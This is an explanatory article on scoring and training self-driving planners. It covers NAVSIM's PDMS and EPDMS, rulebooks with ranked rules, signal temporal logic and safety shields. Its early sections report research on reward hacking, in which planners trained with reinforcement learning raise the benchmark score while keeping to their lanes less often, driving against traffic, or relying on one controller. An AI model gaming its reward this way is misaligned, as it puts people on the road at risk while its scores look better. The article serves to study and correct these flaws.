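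The score also influences planners indirectly, through training data. When a recorded driver came too close to a collision, Tian and colleagues generated alternative speed profiles along the same lane and used the one with the highest PDMS as the training example. The trade-offs built into a benchmark score can therefore end up in what looks like a collection of good driving.

A score that sorts existing planners well may still be a poor thing to maximize. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on a definition that makes the reason precise. A proxy reward correlates with the true one over the situations that some reference driver gets into. Outside those situations the two can differ without limit, and training can take the planner there. Reward hacking occurs when a planner trained on the proxy does worse than the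 reference driver on the true reward. If the planner stays within situations that the reference driver also meets, Liu and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

where r is the correlation, g is the gain on the proxy and χ² measures how far the planner's behaviour has moved from the reference driver's. Gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.9 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain reaches zero when χ² is about 5.3. Beyond that, a higher score no longer guarantees any improvement, even though the score was 90% correlated with good driving at the start.

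### Wrong-way driving at almost no cost

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for this kind of failure in NAVSIM. Their team, from the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs, treats scoring as a chain. A controller executes the requested trajectory, the software measures the resulting motion, turns each measurement into a subscore and combines the subscores. If D is some aspect of the driving and s is its subscore, then

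change in score per change in D = (change in score per change in s) × (change in s per change in D)

If either factor is zero, the score doesn't change with D. The first is zero when the formula omits the subscore, and the second is zero wherever a threshold makes the subscore constant. The controller can also remove information by smoothing the trajectory before it is measured.

NAVSIM calculates whether a car is driving against the traffic but gives the result zero weight in PDMS. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories in 37 scenes by shifting a correct trajectory sideways into the wrong lane without changing its speed. The two trajectories in each pair avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress and had identical time-to-collision and comfort scores. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.8 m against the traffic, but the mean difference in PDMS within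 pairs was only 0.000019.

No planner had been trained to produce those trajectories, so they show only that the score allows the behaviour. To find out whether training produces it, the researchers used the standard NAVSIM test to compare released planners before and after optimization. The table also reports lane keeping, which PDMS omits. A car fails that check if it is more than half a metre from the lane centre for two seconds, not counting junctions.

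| Planner | PDMS before → after | Lane keeping before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 |
| DiffusionDrive, versions 1 and 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 |

The "before" planners had learned by imitating people, and the "after" planners had also been trained with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, four of the five scored higher and kept to their lanes less often. The smaller ReCogDrive planner failed the lane-keeping check in about 20% of scenes, up from 14%. Both ReCogDrive planners also drove against traffic more often.

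The lane-keeping figures need some caution, because Knox and colleagues count staying near the lane centre as a form of reward shaping. A car can drive well and still fail the check if it moves over to give somebody room. Driving against the traffic is harder to justify, though a car may have to do it to pass a parked van.

Raising one driving score can lower another even without training. TOAD searches for better trajectories while the car drives and does not change the planner's learned values. In a set of difficult scenes, one round of search raised the PDMS of the candidate with the highest predicted score by 0.008, but lowered its score for driving direction from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD penalizes discomfort and large departures from the original plan rather than simply using that candidate. After ten rounds, its chosen trajectories scored 0.931 on direction, compared with 0.906 for the candidates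 with the highest predicted scores.

### Thresholds and a forgiving controller

Comfort counts for 2 of the 12 points in PDMS, but Zhu and colleagues found that planners failed the comfort test in only 0.14% of evaluations. Planners can never fail one of the test's six checks, because the simulated car has no lateral acceleration. Almost every trajectory receives the two points, so the comfort term barely distinguishes smooth driving from rough.

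One effect is that many different trajectories tie for the top driving score (PDMS). DiffusionDrive's second version generates 800 candidate trajectories per scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of them shared the top score. The average tie involved about 147 candidates, whose peak sideways acceleration ranged from around 1 m/s² to more than 6 m/s², a difference a passenger would notice.

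A pass/fail comfort test can miss changes in jerk that stay below its threshold, as Plan-R1 shows. After reinforcement learning, its overall score on nuPlan rose from 0.855 to 0.889 when other traffic followed its recorded paths, and it left the road less often. Its average peak jerk along the road rose by 18%, but the share of drives that passed the comfort test hardly changed. A finer comfort score would not overturn every result, however. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass/fail test with three continuous scores, DiffusionDrive's second version kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over the first.

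NAVSIM scores the motion that results when a tracking controller steers a simplified car model along the planned trajectory, which removes some of the plan's roughness before scoring. After reinforcement learning, peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues also smoothed the positions in DiffusionDrive's plans, which removed at least 70% of the heading jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly wobbling plan scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878.

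A controller is supposed to smooth rough plans, and passengers feel only the smoothed motion. But training then does not push the planner to produce smooth plans, so the planner may come to depend on one particular controller.

### Gains that vanished with another controller

To test for that dependence, Zhu and colleagues moved the planners to WorldEngine, a simulator that shows the planner new images as the car moves. The planner makes a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one version, a tracking controller follows each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator puts the car exactly at each position in the plan. Everything else was the same in the 288 scenes, and each planner's first plan was identical in both versions.

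| Planner | Change in PDMS with the tracking controller | Change in PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Optimization improved three planners' performance with one version but worsened it with the other. With the tracking controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before reinforcement learning and 27 after. With playback, the number rose from 26 to 111.

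The damage built up through repeated planning. When the researchers froze Qwen-Drive's first plan and carried it out both ways, the trained planner's score changed by only 0.005. But when it planned again every half second, its new plans generally set higher speeds than the previous plans had set for the same moment, by an average of 2.2 m/s with playback and 0.6 m/s with the controller. In an earlier playback run, 83% of its plans included a slowdown between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan often replaced the slowdown with a higher speed. At one junction, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s over eight updates and left the road. The version trained only by imitation stopped first, then drove on towards the same junction and stayed on the road.

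Playback is less realistic than a tracking controller, since no real car follows its planned positions exactly. The experiment also used four-second scenes in which another planner had failed and the other traffic did not react. Its results can't be used to predict how these planners would behave in a real vehicle. They do undermine the assumption that a gain in PDMS comes from the planner alone, and a carmaker will use its own controller, which won't exactly match either playback or the tracking controller tested.

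### Why NoRD improved

NoRD was also trained on PDMS, but it improved on almost everything Zhu and colleagues measured, including direction and lane keeping, and it kept its gains with both versions of the simulator. Using a benchmark score as a reward therefore doesn't always distort driving.

Part of the explanation may be that NoRD started so far behind. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its trajectories that passed the collision and road gates from 82% to 92%. Its progress score rose because fewer trajectories received a zero, even though its plans became slower and shorter. Training can raise a planner's score by correcting obvious faults, but a planner that already avoids most crashes may have to gain points in other ways. Even after training, NoRD scored lower than the other four had at the start.

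NoRD also chooses from a fixed list of trajectories derived from human driving, so its plans can't wobble in ways no human driver would. This fits Liu and colleagues' result that a proxy is more trustworthy when behaviour stays near the reference. But Qwen-Drive's reward included a term for staying close to the human driver's path, and its gains still reversed. Zhu and colleagues treat the fixed list only as a possible explanation. Testing this would require training the same planner with and without the restriction.

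### NAVSIM's revised score

The second version of NAVSIM replaced PDMS with an extended score, EPDMS, which corrects several of these omissions. As Li and colleagues describe it, EPDMS has the same form but four gates instead of two, adding driving direction and obedience to traffic lights to collisions and the drivable area. The weighted part still includes time to collision and progress, and now also includes lane keeping. One comfort test now covers the car's recent past as well as its plan, and another, called extended comfort, checks whether consecutive plans agree with each other.

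The direction gate corrects the scoring flaw that the wrong-way pairs revealed. When Zhu and colleagues recalculated PDMS for those pairs with direction as a gate, the wrong-way trajectories scored 0.797 lower on average. As an ordinary weighted term, direction would have lowered their scores by only 0.157 with a weight of 2, or 0.278 with a weight of 5.

Rescoring the same trajectories with EPDMS also shrank the gains from optimization. The gain fell from 0.042 to 0.019 for the smaller ReCogDrive, from 0.108 to 0.097 for NoRD, and from 0.029 to 0.003 for DiffusionDrive, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The full EPDMS test adds 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a slightly different position, so the planner must respond to situations outside the recording. On that test, the two ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive did not measurably improve after optimization, and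 all three did much worse on extended comfort. The smaller ReCogDrive's extended comfort score fell from 0.76 to 0.33 in the original scenes.

These planners had trained on PDMS or something close to it, so the results show that EPDMS can detect the side effects of optimizing an older score. They don't show whether EPDMS itself works well as a training target. Li and colleagues used EPDMS as their reward and added a penalty for inconsistent plans that was stronger than the one already in the score. Their planner led on NAVSIM's difficult scenes and also on HUGSIM, a separate simulator where the car's actions affect what it sees next, which is some evidence that it had learned more than how to score well on one benchmark. Like NoRD, the planner picks from a fixed list of trajectories taken from recorded driving.

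EPDMS still has no term for how much room a car leaves when passing someone. A car that overtakes a cyclist closely while staying near the centre of its lane can satisfy every check. If it moves over by a metre for three seconds, it fails lane keeping, and if it travels six metres or more in the oncoming lane within one second, the direction gate reduces its whole score to zero. The official score waives a failure when the human driver in the recording failed the same check, but Li and colleagues did not apply this waiver in training. A planner trained that way could score higher by passing cyclists closely than by giving them room.

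## Ranked rules and what a weighted sum does to them

NAVSIM's score drops to zero after a collision with another road user, but a planner trained on the average score can still trade some collisions for progress. A company that promises "safety before comfort, always" has ruled out that kind of trade, because the promise ranks safety above comfort, whereas a weight sets how much gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another.

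Cars on the road already make choices of this kind. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes two videos. In one, a Waymo vehicle swerves out of its lane, almost into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who has fallen in front of it. In the other, a Tesla drives into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which puts its passengers' comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road.

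### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed rulebooks as a way to write down such priorities. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with an order of priority among them. Each rule gives a trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory complies and rises with the seriousness of the breach.

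The score matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule records only whether the car ever exceeded 45 km/h, slowing down afterward doesn't improve the score. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they score the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes.

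One trajectory is at least as good as another if, on every rule where it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules form a single ranked list, this is lexicographic order. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

A rulebook can leave some rules unranked against each other. Suppose a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the lane line and leave more room. A rulebook might rank "don't get blocked" first without ranking lane keeping against clearance. That rules out stopping but leaves open which way to pass. Developers can settle this later by adding a priority, and Censi and colleagues prove that doing so can't reverse a preference the rulebook already contains. A country can therefore add its own rules and priorities to a common international rulebook. Censi and colleagues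 say that national regulation based on public discussion would ideally set the priorities.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the ordinary weighted sum as the case in which every rule has equal rank. A designer who gives safety a weight of 1,000 and comfort a weight of 1 has therefore not ranked safety above comfort, because a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a loss in safety.

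### Scoring a rule with signal temporal logic

Someone still has to write each rule in a form a computer can score. Many researchers use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. An STL rule combines simple conditions, such as "the gap to the cyclist is at least 1.5 m", using "not", "and", "always", "eventually" and "until". The last three can be limited to a time window, such as the next four seconds.

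STL also gives each rule a robustness, a number saying by how much a trajectory satisfies the rule (positive) or breaks it (negative). In the standard version:

- for a simple condition, it is the amount to spare, such as the gap minus 1.5 m
- "not" reverses the sign
- "and" takes the smaller of two values
- "always" takes the smallest value over time
- "eventually" takes the largest value over time

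If the gap is 2.0, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.8 m at four successive moments, the rule "always at least 1.5 m" has a robustness of −0.1 m.

This robustness depends only on the worst moment. A car that comes within 1.4 m of the cyclist for an instant scores the same as one that stays that close throughout the pass. Joining conditions with "and" can also mislead, because a rule that combines a gap with a speed limit compares metres with km/h, so changing the units can change which one determines the result.

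*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 versions of robustness. In one simulation, the car had to leave its lane to let an ambulance through. With a version that measured only how long a violation lasted, the car drove off the road and never returned to its lane. The paper's own version adds a violation's duration to its size, with a weight to balance the two. This weight brings an exchange rate back inside a single rule, even if the rules are strictly ranked.

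### Why one number can't represent a strict order

Most planners and learning systems need a single number to minimize or maximize. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no such number can represent a strict priority order over two continuous quantities.

If safety is measured on a continuous scale, no formula can give every trajectory a number that matches the order "safety first, then comfort". Suppose one could. At each level of safety, a smooth trajectory would score higher than a rough one, leaving a gap between their numbers. The gaps for different levels couldn't overlap, because every trajectory at a safer level must score higher than every trajectory at a less safe one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the formula can't exist.

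Pass/fail rules avoid the problem because they allow a limited number of outcomes. Three rules, for example, have eight combinations of pass and fail, and anyone can number those from best to worst.

### A reward that keeps the ranking

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, use this to turn a ranked list into a reward. With three rules it is

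R = a³s₁ + a²s₂ + a s₃ + (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃) / 3

where s₁ is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the top rule and 0 if it doesn't, and s₂ and s₃ do the same for the lower rules. Each ρ is a robustness, scaled to lie between −a/2 and a/2. The last term, the average robustness, is there to break ties.

Veer and colleagues set the base a to 2.01, which makes the weights 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The top rule's weight is larger than the other two combined (6.05), so a trajectory that satisfies only the top rule scores higher than one that satisfies only the other two.

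A base well below 2 would fail on a long enough list of rules. At 1.9, with five rules, the top weight is 24.8 and the other four add up to 25.4. The weights must also allow for the tie-breaker, average robustness, which can differ between two trajectories by as much as the base, *a*. The proof therefore requires the top weight to exceed the sum of the lower ones by more than *a*. With three rules and a base of exactly 2, the weights are 8, 4 and 2, and the excess is exactly 2, which is not enough. With a base of 2.01, the excess is 2.07, slightly more than the base.

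The planner first picks the best of 7,776 rough trajectories and then refines it. Veer and colleagues tested it in simulation on a car approaching a stationary vehicle. They gave the planner the exact future movements of the other vehicles. When the car was going too fast to stop, it crossed the dashed line into the next lane if there was a gap, and otherwise passed on the shoulder. When it was slow enough to stop, it did so, breaking a minimum-speed rule, which was the lowest-ranked rule it could break. Each plan took about a tenth of a second to compute.

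However, a pass/fail rule ignores severity. Suppose the car can't avoid a collision. A trajectory that causes a severe collision but stays in lane then ranks above one that causes a minor collision and crosses a dashed line, because both fail the collision rule and only the first passes the lane rule. The car would choose the more severe collision, which Censi and colleagues' kinetic-energy score was meant to prevent.

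### What smoothing does to the order

The exact reward jumps when a rule switches from fail to pass, and common optimization methods need a function without jumps. Veer and colleagues therefore replace each s with a smooth S-shaped curve

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

and set c to 30 in their illustration. A rule that a trajectory only just satisfies now earns little more than half its weight, and one that it only just breaks earns little less than half.

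The following calculation isn't in their paper. It applies those settings to two invented trajectories.

| | Robustness of rules 1, 2 and 3 | Exact reward | Smoothed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just breaks the top rule, clearly meets the others | −0.02, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.38 | 9.25 |
| Just meets the top rule, clearly fails the others | 0.02, −0.5, −0.5 | 7.79 | 4.92 |

The exact reward scores the second trajectory higher, as the ranking requires. The smoothed reward scores the first much higher, because the top rule's contributions to the two trajectories, 2.88 and 5.24, now differ by only 2.37 instead of 8.12.

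If the designer scales distances so that a robustness of 0.02 means 10 cm, the order stays reversed until one trajectory breaks the top rule by nearly 40 cm and the other meets it by the same margin. In Veer and colleagues' tests, the collision rule covers a zone of 10 m by 4 m around each vehicle, so a trajectory could enter the zone by that much without necessarily touching the vehicle. But two lower rules could still outweigh the top rule near its threshold, which would break any promise by the designer that nothing would outweigh it.

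A curve ten times as steep restores the order in this example, but it is almost flat except near the threshold, so it gives the optimizer little indication of which way to move. Choosing among rough trajectories doesn't require a smooth function and could use the exact reward.

Uncertainty causes a larger problem, even without smoothing. The reward preserves the ranking of known outcomes, but averaging it over uncertain outcomes can let the lower rules outweigh a risk of breaking the top one. Suppose one plan certainly satisfies the top rule and breaks the other two, while another satisfies the lower two but might break the top one. Without the tie-breaker, the first plan's reward is 8.12, and the second's expected reward is 6.05 plus 8.12 times its chance of satisfying the top rule. A planner that maximizes expected reward therefore chooses the second plan as long as its chance of breaking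 the top rule is below about 74%.

### When weights can reproduce a ranking

Debreu's result rules out a numerical score that orders every pair of trajectories correctly, but a planner only needs a score that ranks the best trajectory first.

In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's self-driving truck subsidiary, worked out when a weighted sum achieves this. Their theory covers convex problems, in which any mixture of two allowed trajectories is also allowed and costs no more than the same mixture of their costs.

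Consider a car with a target speed of 50 km/h on a road where the limit is 30, and a penalty of (50 − v)² for driving at v km/h. At 30 km/h, driving 1 km/h faster would reduce that penalty by about 40. If the designer adds a penalty of w for each km/h above the limit, the car keeps exactly to the limit whenever w is at least 40, and raising w to 4,000 changes nothing. If the designer instead adds w times the square of the excess, the car drives at 30 + 20/(1 + w) km/h, which is 30.2 km/h when w is 100. This speed is above the limit for any finite w, because a small enough excess adds less penalty than it removes.

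The required weight depends on how much the car gains by breaking the rule. If its target speed is 60 km/h, w must be at least 60. Hajieghrary and colleagues found the same dependence in simulated driving with 25 rules, grouped into safety, legal and comfort tiers. Engineers usually give each tier a much larger weight than the one below it, for example in the ratio 100:10:1. In nine of the 11 types of scenario they could calibrate, the weights that worked were nearly equal across tiers. Where they could calculate a minimum for the comfort weight, it was about 89, but the usual method set it at 10. The usual weights therefore failed because they were too small in the comfort tier, where a rule has to outweigh the benefit of making progress.

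No single set of weights reproduced the ranked solution throughout a drive. A set that worked at one planning step typically failed at the next. Hajieghrary and colleagues propose monitoring the weighted planner and switching to a slower, exact method when the weights fail, but their monitor detected only some of the failures.

Some systems called rulebooks are weighted sums. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) train a car to cross a solid line when something blocks its lane, which German traffic rules allow. Near an obstacle, the collision coefficient stays at 1, while the coefficients for leaving the lane or the road drop to 0.1. The lane and road penalties grow with distance, so before any further scaling, being ten metres off the road carries the same penalty as a collision. The car learns the lawful exception,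 but avoiding collisions doesn't have strict priority over the other rules.

### Planners that follow the order

The direct way to follow a ranking, called the preemptive method, is to solve one problem per rule. The planner finds the lowest possible violation of the top rule, keeps only the trajectories that achieve it, then minimizes violation of the second rule among those, and continues down the list. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a controller that tries to satisfy every rule and, if it can't, relaxes them one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked. The paper also uses this controller to judge finished drives. A trajectory fails if the controller can find another that violates the ranked rules less.

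The preemptive method is slow, and it can commit to a poor solution for a high-ranked rule before it has considered the others. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) keep all the rules in one weighted sum but change the weights during the search. Lower-ranked rules start with enough weight to guide the search, and their weights then shrink relative to those above them. If the process runs long enough, the sum ranks any two trajectories in the right order. For the search itself, the paper proves only that it approaches a point where small changes no longer improve performance on the top rule.

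How quickly the weights shrink affects whether the search finds the correct answer. In a simple test problem with 10,000 starting points, the search succeeded from 2.5% of them when the weights shrank quickly and from all of them when the weights shrank slowly.

Penlington and colleagues then compared Lexicographic Descent with the preemptive method on recorded Waymo scenes, using five ranked rules. In 150 ordinary scenes, the two tied in 117. The preemptive method had larger average violations because of a few scenes, including two in which it left the road and stopped. In 15 versions of a scene where a car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam, moving into the free lane was the better choice under the ranking. Lexicographic Descent did so in 14 and gave the better result in 13, while the preemptive method stayed behind the traffic every time. But Lexicographic Descent had a higher average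 violation of the top rule, collision avoidance, at 0.0038 compared with 0.00006. In one version, the other car pushed it onto the shoulder.

The planner that Penlington and colleagues tested also used weights that were far from a strict order. Each search in the driving tests ran for 480 steps, and at that length the published schedule gives each rule only about 2.2 times the weight of the rule ranked below it. The planner could therefore still trade a small loss on a high-ranked rule for a larger gain on a lower one.

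Halder and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and the car-parts maker ZF, get an exact order by replacing continuous scores with a fixed number of levels for each rule's violations. They write the levels side by side in one binary number, with the top rule on the left. In their example, the collision rule has two levels and takes one binary digit, progress takes three digits and lane keeping takes two. A trajectory at levels 0, 1 and 1 becomes 0 001 01, or 5. One that collides, at levels 1, 4 and 0, becomes 1 100 00, or 48. The planner picks the lowest number, so it always prefers a trajectory that doesn't collide to one that does, however well the second keeps its lane.

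Halder and colleagues tested 12 ranked rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. Their planner took 0.38 s on average, compared with 4.9 s for the preemptive method, which found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. When both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly identical. The planner's average time is still longer than the 0.2 s step between plans, so a car would need faster hardware or software to use it while driving. They intend the planner for cases where no trajectory satisfies every rule, and they want a safety operator or a verification system to approve each deliberate violation.

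### When a trivial gain decides everything

Strict priority lets a tiny difference on a higher rule override a large difference on a lower one. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories with violation scores of 3.005 and 3.006 on the higher rule and 100 and 2 on the lower one. Strict priority selects the first, although the difference of 0.001 probably means nothing. If the top rule were to minimize the probability of a crash, the car would never set off, because driving always carries some risk.

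A ranking can also prioritize the wrong thing. One of Censi and colleagues' illustrative rulebooks ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause. It makes the car hit an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, which seems right. But applied strictly, it would also make the car accept a fatal crash that was someone else's fault to avoid causing a scratched bumper.

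One answer is to group violations into intervals by size. Halder and colleagues suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h could count as the same violation, while 10 km/h would be much worse. Lower-ranked rules then decide between trajectories in the same interval, which can reverse the strict order. In their tests, using more intervals brought the result closer to the strict order, but finer intervals also let smaller differences decide. At any width, two nearly identical violations can fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

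A designer could instead ignore any difference below a tolerance, but this can make the preferences circular. Suppose three trajectories fall short of the required gap by 0, 0.8 and 1.6 cm, each more comfortable than the one before, and the tolerance is 1 cm. The second beats the first on comfort and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third on safety.

Another option is a partial order, which leaves rules unranked when people can't compare them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example. This avoids false precision, but the car still has to act when the rulebook leaves several trajectories unranked. A partial order also doesn't help with safety and comfort, which the commitment does rank.

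People who say "safety before comfort, always" probably mean that comfort must never push safety below an acceptable level, not that every extra millimetre of clearance justifies harder braking. A pass/fail safety rule at the top of the list captures this meaning well if a second rule handles severity once the first has failed. Somebody still has to choose the acceptable level, so ranking the rules doesn't remove the need for a threshold.

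### Testing planners against ranked rules

ScenicRules is a public benchmark that scores planners against ranked rules. Chang and colleagues collected 19 rules from earlier work and put them into seven groups, including safety-critical rules, road compliance, progress and passenger comfort. Nineteen rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so users rank the groups instead. They can change the ranking for a particular setting, for instance by moving progress above road compliance for an ambulance on duty.

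The rules themselves contain many parameters. One rule requires the car to brake by at least a set amount if it will pass within a set distance of a pedestrian or cyclist during a set period and is approaching faster than a set speed. Ranking this rule near the top has little effect if the distance is too short.

Each broken rule adds 2^m to a planner's error value, where m is the number of lower-ranked rules. In a four-rule example, a collision adds 8, breaking the second rule adds 4, and breaking the left or right clearance rule adds 1 each. A car that collides and also passes too close on the right gets 9. For a single drive, the sum preserves the ranking, because breaking all the lower rules together adds less than 8.

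The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from California collision reports. Chang and colleagues ran two planners, one rule-based and one trained by reinforcement learning, 30 times in each, searching for conditions that made them fail. Between 77% and 99% of runs broke at least one rule, though not necessarily a serious one. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based planner had an average error of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained planner 0.25.

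Averages can mislead here for the same reason expected rewards can. With the four-rule weights, a planner that collides in one drive out of ten and is otherwise perfect averages 0.8. A planner that never collides but always passes slightly too close on the right averages 1, which looks worse. Counting how often each planner breaks each rule would show the difference.

Chang and colleagues compared the ranking with human preferences between pairs of trajectories from the Reasonable Crowd study, and the two agreed 80.9% of the time. Rewording a rule could change the result even if the priorities stayed the same. When the rule about staying on the correct side of the road applied only to the car's centre instead of its whole body, 69 of the preferences derived from the ranking changed, and agreement fell by two percentage points.

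### What a step-by-step reward can't express

Reinforcement learning adds a further restriction because most systems use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. It also gives efficient methods for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists.

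A driving example shows how this can happen. A car has to pass two parked vans, and its maker accepts passing both on the left or both on the right, but not weaving. The car returns to the middle of the road between the vans, so at the second van its current state doesn't show which side it chose at the first. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first van on the left and right, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. Both acceptable routes must earn the highest total, so L₁ + L₂ = R₁ + R₂. The two weaving routes earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, which together equal the sum of the two acceptable totals, so at least one weaving route scores at least as high as the acceptable routes.

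Designers can solve this by adding the earlier choice to the state. Many traffic rules need this kind of memory. For example, a rule to stop for one second at a stop sign needs a timer.

Memory doesn't solve the problem of strict priorities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the system could do as well as what it does. Staying able to pull over at any moment would be a modal task. Ranked rules face the difficulty that Debreu identified. Training compares ways of driving by their average reward, so even a pass/fail rule becomes a continuous quantity, the probability of passing. If the probabilities of satisfying two rules can vary independently, no single reward can rank every way of driving strictly by the first rule and then by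 the second. A large enough weight on the first rule may still rank the best way of driving highest, as in the convex case, but a car whose training stops short of the best may have learned to give up some safety for comfort.

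## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces any action that would break a formal safety specification, however much reward the action would earn. A reward alone can only discourage unsafe driving. With a shield in place, the learning system can still improve speed and comfort using the remaining actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described how to compute shields automatically from such a specification.

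### From a rule to a shield

The rule has to be written in a formal language. Alshiekh and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which resembles signal temporal logic except that its basic statements are simply true or false. It can express rules such as "never pass a red light" or "once the valve opens, keep it open for at least three seconds". Any violation of the rule must occur at a definite moment and be impossible for the vehicle to undo later.

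Engineers then write a simplified model of the environment. It leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow for everything relevant that the real environment might do.

Next, an algorithm treats the task as a game. At each step the environment makes any move that the model allows, and the vehicle responds with an action. The vehicle loses if it ever breaks the rule. The algorithm discards the losing states, then the states from which every action could lead to a discarded one, and repeats this until there are no more to discard. From the remaining states, the vehicle can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of those states. For example, a car driving towards a cliff must slow down long before the edge, so the algorithm discards states in which the car is near the cliff and moving too fast,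 even though it has not yet broken the rule.

The method can produce control parameters that nobody chose directly. In one example, a tank must never run dry or reach 100 litres. An open valve lets in at most 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open or closed for three seconds after each change. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could bring the level to 100. If the engineers had assumed a maximum inflow of 3 litres a second, the limit would have been 90.

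A shield can sit before or after the learner, the part of the system that trains by trial and error. If it sits before, it gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. If it sits after, it replaces the learner's choice with a safe action whenever that choice is unsafe. The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. Placing the shield after also works with a planner that has stopped learning.

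### What the first experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive round a block without hitting the walls. Constructing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

They also tested robots in two small grid worlds with walls, one of which also had bombs and the other a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots collected penalties for unsafe moves. In the larger world, the only robot to find the best route submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for blocked ones. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the learner's performance. In the water tank, learners reached the best policy with or without a shield, but sooner with one.

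These results come from small worlds, and the researchers had an exact model of each grid world. In Seaquest, the shield took the oxygen level directly from the simulator. A car has to estimate the quantities its shield needs from sensor data.

### A 22-metre gap on a 5-metre grid

The game needs a finite number of states, so engineers divide distances and speeds into cells. Suppose the rule is to keep the RSS distance, which was 22 m in an earlier example with both cars at 20 m/s. On a grid of 5 m cells, gaps of 21 m and 24 m fall into the same cell, although only the second is safe. If engineers class the whole cell as unsafe, the car must keep 25 m. If they class it as safe, the gap may shrink to 20 m, and the proof no longer applies to the real road.

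Dividing speed into cells can make a larger difference. With cells 5 m/s wide, a cautious model must assume that the rear car is travelling at nearly 25 m/s and the front car at only 20 m/s. The formula then gives a gap of 44 m, which the distance grid rounds up to 45 m. Rounding for safety has doubled the gap, even though no parameter specifies 45 m.

Smaller cells reduce the error but take more computation. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepared shields for a simulated robot. When they cut the width of the position cells from 0.10 to 0.06 units and refined the heading in proportion, preparation time rose from about 3 minutes to 19.

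The model can also leave out events that happen in real traffic. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm counts any event that the model excludes as a win for the vehicle, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. If a real driver brakes harder than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds, and the shield may allow any action from then on. As with b_max in RSS, wider limits cover more real events but leave the car fewer permitted actions.

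### Control barrier functions

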